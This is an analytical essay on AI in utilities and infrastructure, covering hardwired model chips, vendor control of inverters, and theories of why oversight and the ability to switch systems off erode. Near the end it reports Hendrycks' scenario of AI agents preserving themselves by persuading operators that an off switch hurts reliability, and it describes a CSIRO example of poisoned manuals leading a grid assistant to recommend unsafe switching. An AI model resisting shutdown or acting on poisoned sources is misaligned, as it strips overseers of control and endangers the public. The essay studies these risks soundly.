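The HC1 runs no other model. Taalas told reporters that customers can still set how much text the model considers at once and adjust its behaviour with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves the original table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, so the chip calculates with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, a common size, needs about 131,000, or less than 1% as many.

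Suppose a utility finds that the model gives dangerous advice about one type of valve. The utility could train an adapter on correct answers, or have ordinary software block questions about that valve. Either fix might work for the questions staff think to test, but the faulty weights would remain, so a differently worded question might bring the bad advice back.

The same rigidity means that the weights the utility tested in March will still be in use in December, and that an intruder on the network can't rewrite them, though one might load a harmful adapter. For a narrow task that changes little, a utility could reasonably prefer this to a vendor's unannounced updates.

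The HC1 is far too big for a pump controller. It measures up to 815 square millimetres, almost as large as Nvidia's H100, according to Wccftech's *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*. Taalas reported using 30 chips together for DeepSeek R1, a much larger model.

### Equipment that outlives its model

OT often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with 3 to 5 years for ordinary IT, according to the NIST handbook on OT security by Stouffer and colleagues. Cloud language models have much shorter lives. The AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and withdrew it from its programming interface 16 months later, in October 2025. At that rate, a controller that relied on cloud models would need nine in succession over a 12-year life. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, but a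 plant that can test control changes only during its annual shutdown may have to wait most of a year to test a replacement.

A model stored in a device keeps running after its support ends. A small network that recognises the vibrations of a worn bearing may remain accurate as long as the pump stays the same. But over 12 years, the plant will probably replace the pump, the sensors or both. The model may then become less accurate, and by that time the vendor may no longer have anyone who knows how to retrain it.

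A hardwired model has already aged by the time its chip is ready, because designing and making the chip takes time. Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024 and was 19 months old when Taalas announced the HC1. A machine fitted with an HC1 in 2026 and kept for 12 years would still be running the 2024 model in 2038. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, presumed that Taalas has "quite a long lead time" for new models. CNX Software reported that Taalas planned to put a second model on the same type of silicon within months and to start deploying a new generation of chips by the end of 2026.

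### Control that the vendor keeps

The connection that delivers updates can also let a vendor switch a product off. One example is the solar inverter, with or without AI, which converts direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Many inverters connect to their maker's servers for monitoring and updates.

In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working at homes in the United States and elsewhere. A commercial dispute followed between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier. Three unnamed people told Reuters that someone had disabled the inverters from China. Reuters could not determine how many had stopped. It is unclear from public accounts whether someone sent a command or a licensing check inside the inverters locked them, but in either case the owners had lost control of their equipment.

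In May 2025, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices that the product documents didn't list. One of the two said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from Chinese suppliers. Reuters did not name the makers and could not determine how many units the experts had examined. The report doesn't establish how common such devices are or why they are there. They could be leftover parts or a convenience for service staff. An undocumented device with its own radio link is a security problem either way, because its traffic bypasses the owner's firewall.

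Grid operators in continental Europe prepare for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. The grid would lose that much if 600,000 home inverters, each delivering 5 kilowatts, stopped together on a sunny afternoon. A single faulty update from a vendor could cause this without any hostile command. An owner who disconnects an inverter from the vendor to avoid this risk also loses the vendor's fixes.

### Chips that AI designs and people can't easily read

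AI can design a component that engineers don't understand, even when the component itself contains no AI. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, working with the Indian Institute of Technology, uses AI to design the metal structures that guide radio signals inside wireless chips. Each finished structure is a fixed pattern of metal, and the AI plays no part after the chip is made.

Engineers usually assemble these structures from textbook parts, such as coils and capacitors, and adjust them until the signal flows as intended. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, an earlier paper from the Princeton group, describes the reverse, called inverse design. The engineer specifies the performance, and software looks for a layout that delivers it. The software divides the available area into tiles and decides whether each one gets metal or stays empty,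 so the result looks something like a QR code. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles has 2³²⁴ possible layouts, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

A genetic algorithm searches this space by scoring many layouts, combining and slightly altering the best, and repeating. Running a full electromagnetic simulation of every candidate would take too long, so a neural network trained on earlier simulations estimates the scores. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a similar method, in which about 75,000 generated circuits were expanded to 600,000 training samples and each prediction took under a millisecond. Engineers can then run the full simulation on the most promising layouts and measure the finished chip.

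*Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* (Sullivan, 2025), an article from Princeton's engineering school, reports that the Princeton method cut weeks of skilled work to hours. Sengupta said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He added that the AI also produces faulty arrangements, which human designers have to correct. *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (Princeton University, 2025) announced a grant of nearly $10 million to automate such design. The project's advisory board includes senior staff from Nokia Bell Labs, Ericsson and Qualcomm.

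Using a structure like this can be reasonable, because an engineer can measure most of what they need to know about it. It has one function, and a few curves describe how much signal it passes and reflects at each frequency. A laboratory can measure those curves across the whole working range, and new data won't change how the metal responds. Nobody could test a chlorine-dosing model so thoroughly, because heat, mud, flow and pollution can combine in too many ways in a river.

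Understanding a layout matters more when the chip fails. Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that engineers have no established method for finding out what went wrong if the search misses its target or performance shifts after manufacture. They tried using a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to explain the layouts. They asked it to describe an equivalent circuit made of familiar parts and predict how the structure would behave. They gave it each layout as text and the simulated properties of a few simple shapes, but no calculator or simulator.

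The model traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but it identified the intended frequency to within 15% for only three of the eight layouts that a genetic algorithm had designed. Most of the error in its predictions came from the circuit it had proposed, and less came from its arithmetic. An engineer could therefore receive a clear explanation and consistent calculations for a circuit that doesn't quite match the metal layout.

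The model was better at repairing designs. Zhou and Sengupta gave it seven failed designs and allowed it to change up to 12 tiles in each, with five simulations to check its work. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one design it found a patch of metal connected only to ground and moved the connection to the signal path by changing two tiles. It predicted that the signal loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46.

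Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair once and did not test random edits with the same number of simulations, so it is unclear how much of the final result came from the model's analysis of the circuit. The first edits are some evidence that the analysis helped, because they improved all seven designs before the model was given simulation results for any change. Only two of those designs met the specification at that stage.

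## Theory: why understanding and supervision may decline as use grows

An engineer can use a radio chip without understanding its layout because a laboratory can measure nearly everything the chip will do. Since 1960, several writers have argued that people can't manage larger automated systems this way, and that the problem gets worse as people rely on them more. Five of these arguments recur in current writing about AI in infrastructure. None assumes that a machine has its own aims, and four predate modern machine learning.

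### Machines that act before people can judge them

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines perform many tasks far faster than people do, and that people may take much longer to understand what a machine did than the machine took to do it. They may understand it eventually, but possibly too late to prevent damage. He concluded that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" by human slowness alone.

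An off switch doesn't solve this, because someone has to know when to press it. Wiener compared an operator who lacks this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense where their limbs are. Even a slow machine can do harm before its operator has any warning. In one of Wiener's examples, a factory set to make as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped it.

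A machine's behavior is harder to predict when it learns. Wiener described checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy after studying past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* a few months later. He wrote that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that a machine's apparent intentions come from its programmer (Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel could be right without refuting Wiener, because a program can follow every instruction and still act before anyone has worked out what those instructions will make it do.

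A better answer is for engineers to decide in advance how the system should respond. A protective relay on a power line detects a short circuit and has the line disconnected in about a tenth of a second. No operator approves this, yet few people would say that grid operators have lost control of their relays, because engineers chose the rule and tested it. Bainbridge (1983) likewise argued in *Ironies of Automation* that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

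Judging a system in advance works only as well as its designers' foresight. A relay responds to a few electrical measurements, but a learned dosing model responds to more combinations of readings than its designers could ever list. Wiener advised anyone who couldn't intervene in time to make sure beforehand that the machine's purpose was the one they really wanted. He seems to have thought people could do much more of this thinking than they did. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

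### Programs that outlast the people who understood them

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum extended Wiener's point that understanding may come late, arguing that for some programs it might never come. He observed that teams build large programs over many years, and most of the original programmers have moved on by the time anyone uses them. This matters less if a program rests on an explicit theory. A user who doubted an answer from Mathlab, an early algebra program, could check it against mathematics. But programmers had built many government and military programs by combining techniques until they worked, so newcomers had no theory to consult.

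He concluded that organisations end up making decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and that nobody can safely change those rules, because any large modification will probably break the program. By then, too many people depend on the program to scrap it. His example was the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked or could replace. Four years later, *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), described a computing centre that depended on programs whose structure only their author, "if anyone, understands".

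Operating systems have proved less rigid than he feared. Thousands of programmers contribute to Linux and release a new version every nine or ten weeks, though none of them understands all of it. They divide the work into parts with agreed interfaces, and test and review changes. But the US tax agency has spent decades trying to replace its Individual Master File, a taxpayer database from the 1960s. How programmers build and maintain a large program probably matters more than its size.

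Dividing knowledge among specialists is therefore a serious reply to Weizenbaum, and one of his students, Ronni Rosenberg, helped make it precise. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980) argues that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and why. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. On this view, nobody needs to understand everything, as long as each person understands enough for their own task.

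This division among specialists can still fail. A fault may lie between two specialists' areas, so someone has to know how the parts fit together. The specialists also have to be available when needed. In infrastructure they may work for a vendor and answer email only on weekdays, so a technician at a waterworks may get little help from them at 2 a.m.

Machine learning strengthens Weizenbaum's argument in one way, because the developers of a neural network never had a line-by-line account of its decisions, whereas the programmers he described had an understanding of their programs and took it with them when they left. It also weakens the argument, because developers can retrain a network without such an account, so it isn't immune to change like the patchwork programs he described. But they have difficulty correcting one behaviour and being sure they haven't changed others.

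A programmer who blogs as Natalie extends the argument to ordinary code written by language models. In her view, people learn a program's logic largely by writing it, so a team that generates its code may never learn how it works. The team can still read and test the code, though many teams adopt such tools partly to save the time that takes.

### Supervisors who lose the practice they need

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation erodes the skills operators need in an emergency. Designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. The skills needed to take over fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and may make it oscillate. Operators usually have to step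 in after something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who arrives because of an alarm doesn't have that knowledge, and watching a screen all night is a poor way to get it. Bainbridge cited research that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

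Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a chlorine pump is wearing out, its controller runs it faster, so the chlorine reading stays normal until the pump reaches its top speed.

The harm from lost skills may take a generation to appear. In the early 1980s, former manual operators supervised many of the new automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators wouldn't have. Her examples were industrial processes and aircraft autopilots, so her argument doesn't depend on machine learning.

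She also proposed remedies, which suggest that the decline is not inevitable. Operators can run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The plant can shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Airlines already make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. The main obstacle for a utility is that paying people to practise uses up some of the savings from automation.

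Supervision is also difficult when the computer makes better decisions than the operator could. If it weighs more factors and works faster, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet the company may have bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Rosenberg saw a similar dilemma, in which users either redo the computer's work or accept its output uncritically.

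People can often supervise a system without knowing how to do its work, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Someone at a waterworks can test a hand sample for enough chlorine without knowing how to calculate the dose. This works when the result is easy to measure and appears soon enough to act on. It helps less with a model that predicts which transformers will fail next year.

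*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on the website of the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, applies the argument to the usual remedies of training, procedures and design. These often treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few would succeed if people didn't adapt to circumstances. Bainbridge had made part of this point, noting that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

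Other writers have applied Bainbridge's argument to AI. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on a software practitioner's blog, applies it to office workers who monitor AI agents. Anna Corsaro, a security analyst, argues in HSToday's *When Models Reshape Systems* that as a model becomes more reliable in routine conditions, operators lose the ability to step in when it reaches its limits. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but language models add a new difficulty because their wrong answers often read as well as their right ones.

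### Accidents that nobody foresaw

The sociologist Charles Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He assumed that parts of any large system fail now and then. In some systems, the parts also affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see, which he called interactive complexity. Some systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that they have little slack and one failure leads to the next before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident from a combination of small failures. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

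In the Three Mile Island accident, which involved no learned model, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Thinking the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Testing can't rule out such accidents, because the number of possible combinations of failures grows much faster than the number of components. A plant with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible groups of three. Most are harmless, but engineers can't test them all to find the harmful ones. Backup equipment helps with single failures but adds components, which creates more combinations.

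Coupling is often easier to reduce than complexity. The invented waterworks is fairly loosely coupled because its reservoir gives staff four hours to sort out a problem.

AI may allow failures to spread between organisations that have no physical connection. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from the Australian science agency CSIRO, identify shared models, data and automated tools as possible routes, which would not appear on a map of pipes and cables. In their hypothetical example, an attacker corrupts one of the manuals or vendors' notices that a grid operator's AI assistant draws on. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, a tired operator accepts it, and other tools reuse the same bad information. The example shows how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is.

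One proposed remedy is "bounded deployment", which limits what an AI system may do, what it connects to and how much harm it can cause, and includes a way to undo its changes. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling.

Corsaro gives examples of small changes with large effects. In one, a slight shift in a model's confidence score leads an operator to reclassify a low-priority alert, which shifts resources and affects other teams. These examples too are illustrations, and she has no data for her broader claim that such weaknesses don't appear in testing. She also attributes some surprises to models that reorganise themselves as conditions change. In many deployed models, however, the weights stay fixed between updates and only the inputs change. This is better for control because engineers can rerun the same inputs and study what happened.

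Perrow's critics pointed to organisations that seemed to contradict his theory. In the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a company running a nuclear plant. These "high-reliability organisations", as the researchers called them, ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported mistakes. In a crisis, the person who knew most could make the decision, whatever their rank.

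The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents despite the good safety record, and he judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. A good safety record can therefore reflect luck as well as skill.

Even if the Berkeley group was right, its examples are hard for a utility to copy. An aircraft carrier has thousands of people aboard who practise constantly with their equipment. A utility that installs AI because it can't hire enough skilled staff has too few such people to begin with, and if Bainbridge is right, the AI will weaken the skills of those it has.

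Anyone arguing against automation also has to consider how simpler systems run by people fail. In May 2000, contaminated water in Walkerton, Ontario, killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill. The town's waterworks was simple, and its operators had been adding too little chlorine and logging invented readings. The public inquiry concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors on the contaminated well would have prevented the outbreak. An automated system could still be safer than a simple one run this way, even if it occasionally failed in a way nobody foresaw.

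### Useful answers without explanations

The most recent of the five arguments, made by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain in *Intellectual Debt* (2019), centers on machine learning. Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people accumulate when they use an answer that works and leave the explanation for later. His first example is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. Its leaflet states that nobody knows how it does so, but doctors prescribe it anyway. Machine learning produces such answers easily and in large numbers, people build on them, and one model's output becomes another's input. Zittrain concludes that the debts add up until people rely on a body of answers that nobody can properly check when circumstances change.

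An accurate model can make understanding decline further, because its users have little reason to look for an explanation. Harvard Law School lists a later lecture by Zittrain subtitled "What's Wrong When Machine Learning Gets it Right".

Systems that respond to one another's outputs can cause trouble even without machine learning. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking extremely high prices for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other charged 1.2706 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and the higher one peaked at around $23.7 million. Each rule was easy to understand alone, but apparently neither seller had considered how the two would interact.

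The best reply to Zittrain, also from medicine, is that people can predict what something will do without understanding how it works. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971, and they used it reasonably well because they knew what a given dose would do. Meteorologists, by contrast, know the physics of the atmosphere very well but still can't forecast the weather on a particular day two months ahead. An operator mostly needs to predict what a system will do. Financial firms relied on the same distinction in 2026 when they told the Bank of England that they wanted more testing and monitoring because they could no longer trace how complex models reach their outputs.

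Engineers can use simple statistics to estimate how much testing a model needs. If a model has a probability p of making a dangerous error in each decision, the chance that it passes n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n faultless tests an engineer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. A dosing model that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year. Its testers would need about 315,000 faultless decisions, or three years' worth, to be 95% confident that it will average less than one dangerous error a year. A simulator might run that many in an afternoon, but the results would be valid only if the simulated river behaved like the real one.

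The calculation holds only while future conditions resemble the tested ones. Knowing the mechanism helps most when they don't. Three years of perfect results on river water don't show whether cleaner borehole water needs a different dose, but an engineer who knows that organic matter uses up chlorine can predict that it will before anyone has tested it.

### From "no individual understands it" to "nobody can control it"

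People who use these arguments often move from the claim that no individual understands a system to the claim that nobody can control it. That doesn't follow by itself. No individual understands every part of a national power grid, and control rooms keep grids running every day. The conclusion needs four further premises:

1. The people who understand the parts can't combine their knowledge in time.
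2. Tests don't predict the system's behaviour well enough in the conditions it will meet.
3. No independent monitor or limit will contain the errors that the tests miss.
4. Nobody can keep the service going without the system.

If any of these premises is false, people still have at least some control. For example, a town that can dose its water by hand can recover even if it failed to prevent the first mistake. Each of the five arguments supports only some of the premises.

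| Argument | Part of effective control at risk | Premise it supports | Does it need machine learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Seeing and intervening in time | Knowledge comes too late | No, though learning makes behaviour harder to foresee |
| Weizenbaum | Judging the system and changing it | Specialists can't put the knowledge together | No, though with a learned model nobody may ever have had it |
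| Bainbridge | Judging, intervening and carrying on | Nobody can run the service by hand | No |
| Perrow | Seeing what is happening and intervening | Tests and safety devices miss some combinations of failures | No, though shared models can add hidden connections |
| Zittrain | Judging whether an answer still holds | Tests stop predicting when conditions change | Mostly |

At the invented waterworks, the vendor's engineers may be asleep and the tests may have missed the effect of slime on a probe. The town still has safe water if a monitor with its own sensor switches the pump back to the old multiplication, or if somebody on the night shift knows the right dose. But those protections can disappear one at a time without anyone deciding to give up control. An upgrade might connect the monitor to the model's probe, or the last operator who can dose by hand might retire, and nobody will notice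 either loss as long as the model works.

On a power grid, specialists can't consult one another in the seconds after a fault, and staff can't balance supply and demand by hand. Control there depends much more on limits engineers set beforehand, and on whether those limits still work when the AI is wrong.

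## Theory: why a system that can be switched off may be left on

Operators who can stop an AI system may still have good reasons to leave it running. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can change the technology. Early on, they can change it easily but know too little to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his description of what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

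In Collingridge's example, people in 1908 could still have changed the car's design and use fairly easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, decades later, too much else depended on cars to change them easily. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, technologies become entrenched because they grow interdependent, so changing one means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates the dilemma and adds a political obstacle, since groups with an interest in the technology form around it and resist control.

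At the invented waterworks, removing the dosing model in its first month would mean going back to the old multiplication. Six years later, the works may have cut its night shift and scrapped the old controller. If it removed the model then, the vendor would lose a contract, and the manager who promised the savings would have to explain why they had ended.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake can be found quickly and both finding and undoing it cost little. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, for instance by relying on many small units instead of a few large ones. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to buy without some idea of how frequent and serious mistakes will be. If prediction is as hopeless early on as Collingridge claimed, his advice is hard to apply.

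Croy thinks people can usually predict a technology's effects to some degree. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Infrastructure AI resembles the electric car in this respect, because engineers knew what under-dosed water does to a town long before anyone trained a dosing model. But they know much less about how often a particular model will fail, or how soon staff will forget how to manage without it.

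### The decision to switch off

Dependence can be written as a simple decision. Let p be the probability that the AI causes a serious accident if it stays on tonight, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of going without the AI. Leaving it on has an expected cost of p × H, and stopping it costs C. Operators who want the lower expected cost will stop it when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Suppose one unit of cost is what the waterworks pays a trained operator to cover one night, and an accident would cost 1,000 units. C is 1 while such an operator is on call, and it rises as the fallback disappears. If nobody at the works has dosed by hand for years, C might reach 100: 20 for an emergency contractor, 30 for water tankers on standby, and 50 for the 5% chance that unpractised staff cause the same accident themselves.

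| Fallback at the works | C | Operators stop the AI when p exceeds | Response if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operator on call | 1 | 0.1% | Stop |
| Operator needs help from another works | 10 | 1% | Stop |
| Nobody on site can dose by hand | 100 | 10% | Leave on |

The AI is no more accurate in the last row than in the first, and an accident would be just as bad, but a warning that would have led staff to stop the model in its first year no longer does. By then, leaving it on is the right decision, because stopping would cause a loss of 100 units to avoid an expected loss of 20, so any mistake was in letting the fallback lapse.

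On the same figures, the fallback is worth 19 units per warning, since the works loses 1 unit on a 2% warning with a trained operator on call and 20 units in expected harm without one. If there are two such warnings a year, the fallback is worth 38 units a year, so keeping an operator in practice is worthwhile at 30 units a year but not at 60. Croy's objection applies here, because a works that has just bought its model can only guess how many warnings to expect.

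### What the calculation leaves out

Operators can usually restrict an AI without turning it off completely. The waterworks could stop the model from setting the chlorine dose below 1.5 grams per cubic metre. Suppose this limit costs 5 units in extra chlorine and complaints about the taste, and removes nine tenths of the risk. Even with no fallback, the limit is then better than doing nothing once p exceeds about 0.6%, far below the 10% needed to justify a complete stop. But an engineer has to build the limit beforehand, and it won't help if the model mistakenly adds too much chlorine.

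Operators also don't know p. The slimed probe triggers no alarm at first, so p may be high on a night when it looks like zero. A person who understands the river might suspect trouble after heavy rain, while someone who doesn't may be unable to tell a 0.05% risk from a 5% one. As operators lose this knowledge, the danger becomes harder to notice and harder to act on. A test can sometimes resolve the doubt quickly. If a hand sample takes 20 minutes and the reservoir holds four hours of water, it is better to test before deciding whether to switch the system off.

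The people who decide whether to switch off a model may not bear the consequences. If the waterworks would pay for only a tenth of the harm from an accident, with residents bearing the rest, it will treat H as 100. Its threshold is then 1% with a trained operator on call. Without any fallback, C falls from 100 to 55, because the works would also pay for only a tenth of the harm its unpractised staff might cause. The threshold is then 55%, so the works would save money by leaving on a model with an even chance of causing an accident. A night-shift worker may also leave the model on, fearing the blame for a needless shutdown more than a share of the blame for an accident caused by the model. The bias can also favour switching off, because the person who orders an unnecessary shutdown may suffer nothing when it leaves a hospital without water.

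Finally, C depends on how long the AI stays off. A retired operator might cover one night for a small fee, but not six months. Organisations that went back to manual work, as Klarna did when it rehired staff, could spread that cost over time.

### How competition can raise the cost of stopping

So far the fallback has lapsed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, offers one explanation of why that might happen widely. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he tells a speculative story in which companies at first check their AI's work carefully, then drop the checks to save money after months or years without needing to correct it. Companies that refuse to delegate lose business to those that do. Eventually AI agents become so embedded in essential functions, such as power grids and financial systems, that they are hard to deactivate.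 *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the point about power grids but adds little independent support, because its discussion draws heavily on the same paper.

He argues more generally that selection favors AI systems that are hard to remove, because people are more likely to deactivate a system that is easy to deactivate than one tightly integrated into daily operations. As an invented example, suppose utilities run 100 systems of each kind, all equally accurate, and every year remove 20% of the remaining easy ones and 5% of the remaining difficult ones. After ten years, about 11 easy systems and 60 difficult ones are left, so 85% of the survivors are difficult to remove. This would happen even if the systems had no goal of surviving and the utilities had no preference for tightly integrated systems.

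This result depends on buyers. If they insisted on systems they could remove, vendors would have a reason to supply them, and new installations could offset the losses. Hendrycks also expects some agents to preserve themselves deliberately, for instance by persuading their operators that an easily accessible off switch makes them less reliable. That requires much more than selection among ordinary products, because the agent has to model its operators and act on a goal.

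*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour and judgement. According to the paper, this could happen without deliberate action by AI systems, because people and institutions follow their local incentives. The paper is mostly about whole societies, but one of its mechanisms, "anticipatory disinvestment", applies directly to the fallback. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the human skill, and the loss of that skill makes the AI more necessary.

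Suppose it takes three years to train a water operator, and a waterworks expects to automate dosing in four. Hiring an apprentice looks wasteful, and a young person choosing a career may decide the training isn't worthwhile. If the automation then arrives late or works badly, the town will be short of operators. C can therefore start to rise before the AI controls any pumps.

Competition can stop an organisation from fixing this alone. Suppose two contractors bid to run a town's waterworks for a year. One bids 500 units of money, and the other bids 530 to pay for its staff to practise dosing the water by hand. In a normal year the town would see no difference in the water, so it may well choose the cheaper bid. The careful contractor can win only if the town asks for the practice. Ideally, the town would also watch a night of manual operation before signing.

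But many utilities have no direct competitors. A household can't switch to another set of water mains, and a town that owns its works can decide to pay for spare staff. Pressure on budgets and prices may have a similar effect to competition, but usually more slowly. The argument fits battery trading and banking better, where a firm that waits for human approval can lose money within minutes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues need this assumption to predict that AI will displace people from almost every role in society. But a single works could become dependent on AI without any further progress, because its operators could forget how to dose by hand while using the model they already have.

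### An obstacle that preparation can reduce

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine the off switch as part of a failure-mode analysis, which studies how harmful processes could develop and which barriers might stop them. They agree that disconnecting a computer is often a practical safeguard. It works if people identify the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and don't create a greater hazard by stopping them. They also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If the dosing model has already sent a wrong forecast to the chemical supplier's ordering software, stopping the model won't cancel the delivery.

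Dependence is a further obstacle in their account, because an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI may still find it very hard to do so if it has no workable alternative. They write that this outcome is "not inevitable", since independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures can make an interruption less harmful. In the waterworks example, these measures bring C down from 100 towards 1.

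A backup that shares the AI's faults, such as a second copy of the AI, is not independent. Testing the procedure also lets managers measure C. Without a test, they might believe C is 1 and discover during an emergency that it is 100, or believe it is 100 and leave a faulty model running when staff could have managed without it.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a conceptual analysis. They list what intervention depends on, including being able to observe and isolate the process, but do not measure any of it or estimate how often organisations keep a usable fallback. They also consider the objection that institutions will adapt, as they did in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. They reply that improvement is possible, as it was in those fields, but that this doesn't establish whether it will come soon enough in a particular deployment.

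### The case for expecting control to last

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products, which requires organisations to change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so a utility may take years to put even an excellent model in charge of a pump. Rapid improvement in models would therefore not by itself refute their argument.

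Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but outside researchers found in 2021 that it missed about two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such failures are a reason why organisations will and should adopt AI carefully. The example also counts somewhat against their argument, because hundreds of hospitals were already using the tool when the researchers published their results.

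Narayanan and Kapoor don't think control requires a person to check every output. Engineers can limit an AI's permissions, monitor it, and add circuit breakers that trip when something looks wrong. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI in these ways. If so, organisations would keep paying people to understand their systems. Bainbridge's objection would still apply, because someone who supervises a dosing model every day may never practise setting doses.

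They prefer a policy of resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb and recover from failures even if it can't predict them. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure. For a region's waterworks, resilience could mean buying models from several vendors, so that a bad update disables six plants instead of forty. In the switch-off calculation, resilience lowers both H and C.

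Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competing companies often cut corners on safety, but argue that ordinary regulation has dealt with this in many industries, including steamboats and mining. Regulation can also protect a fallback. For example, regulators require all airlines to train pilots for emergencies, so no airline can undercut the others by skipping the training.

Customers can replace a vendor, which should discourage vendors from exploiting customers' dependence on them. This helps with slow problems such as rising prices or model drift, but a waterworks whose reservoir will run dry in four hours can't change vendors in time. A replacement model also leaves the waterworks as dependent on AI as before. Even for slow problems, an owner needs to have tested the change beforehand, and only a minority of the British financial firms with critical cloud suppliers had tested their exit plans.

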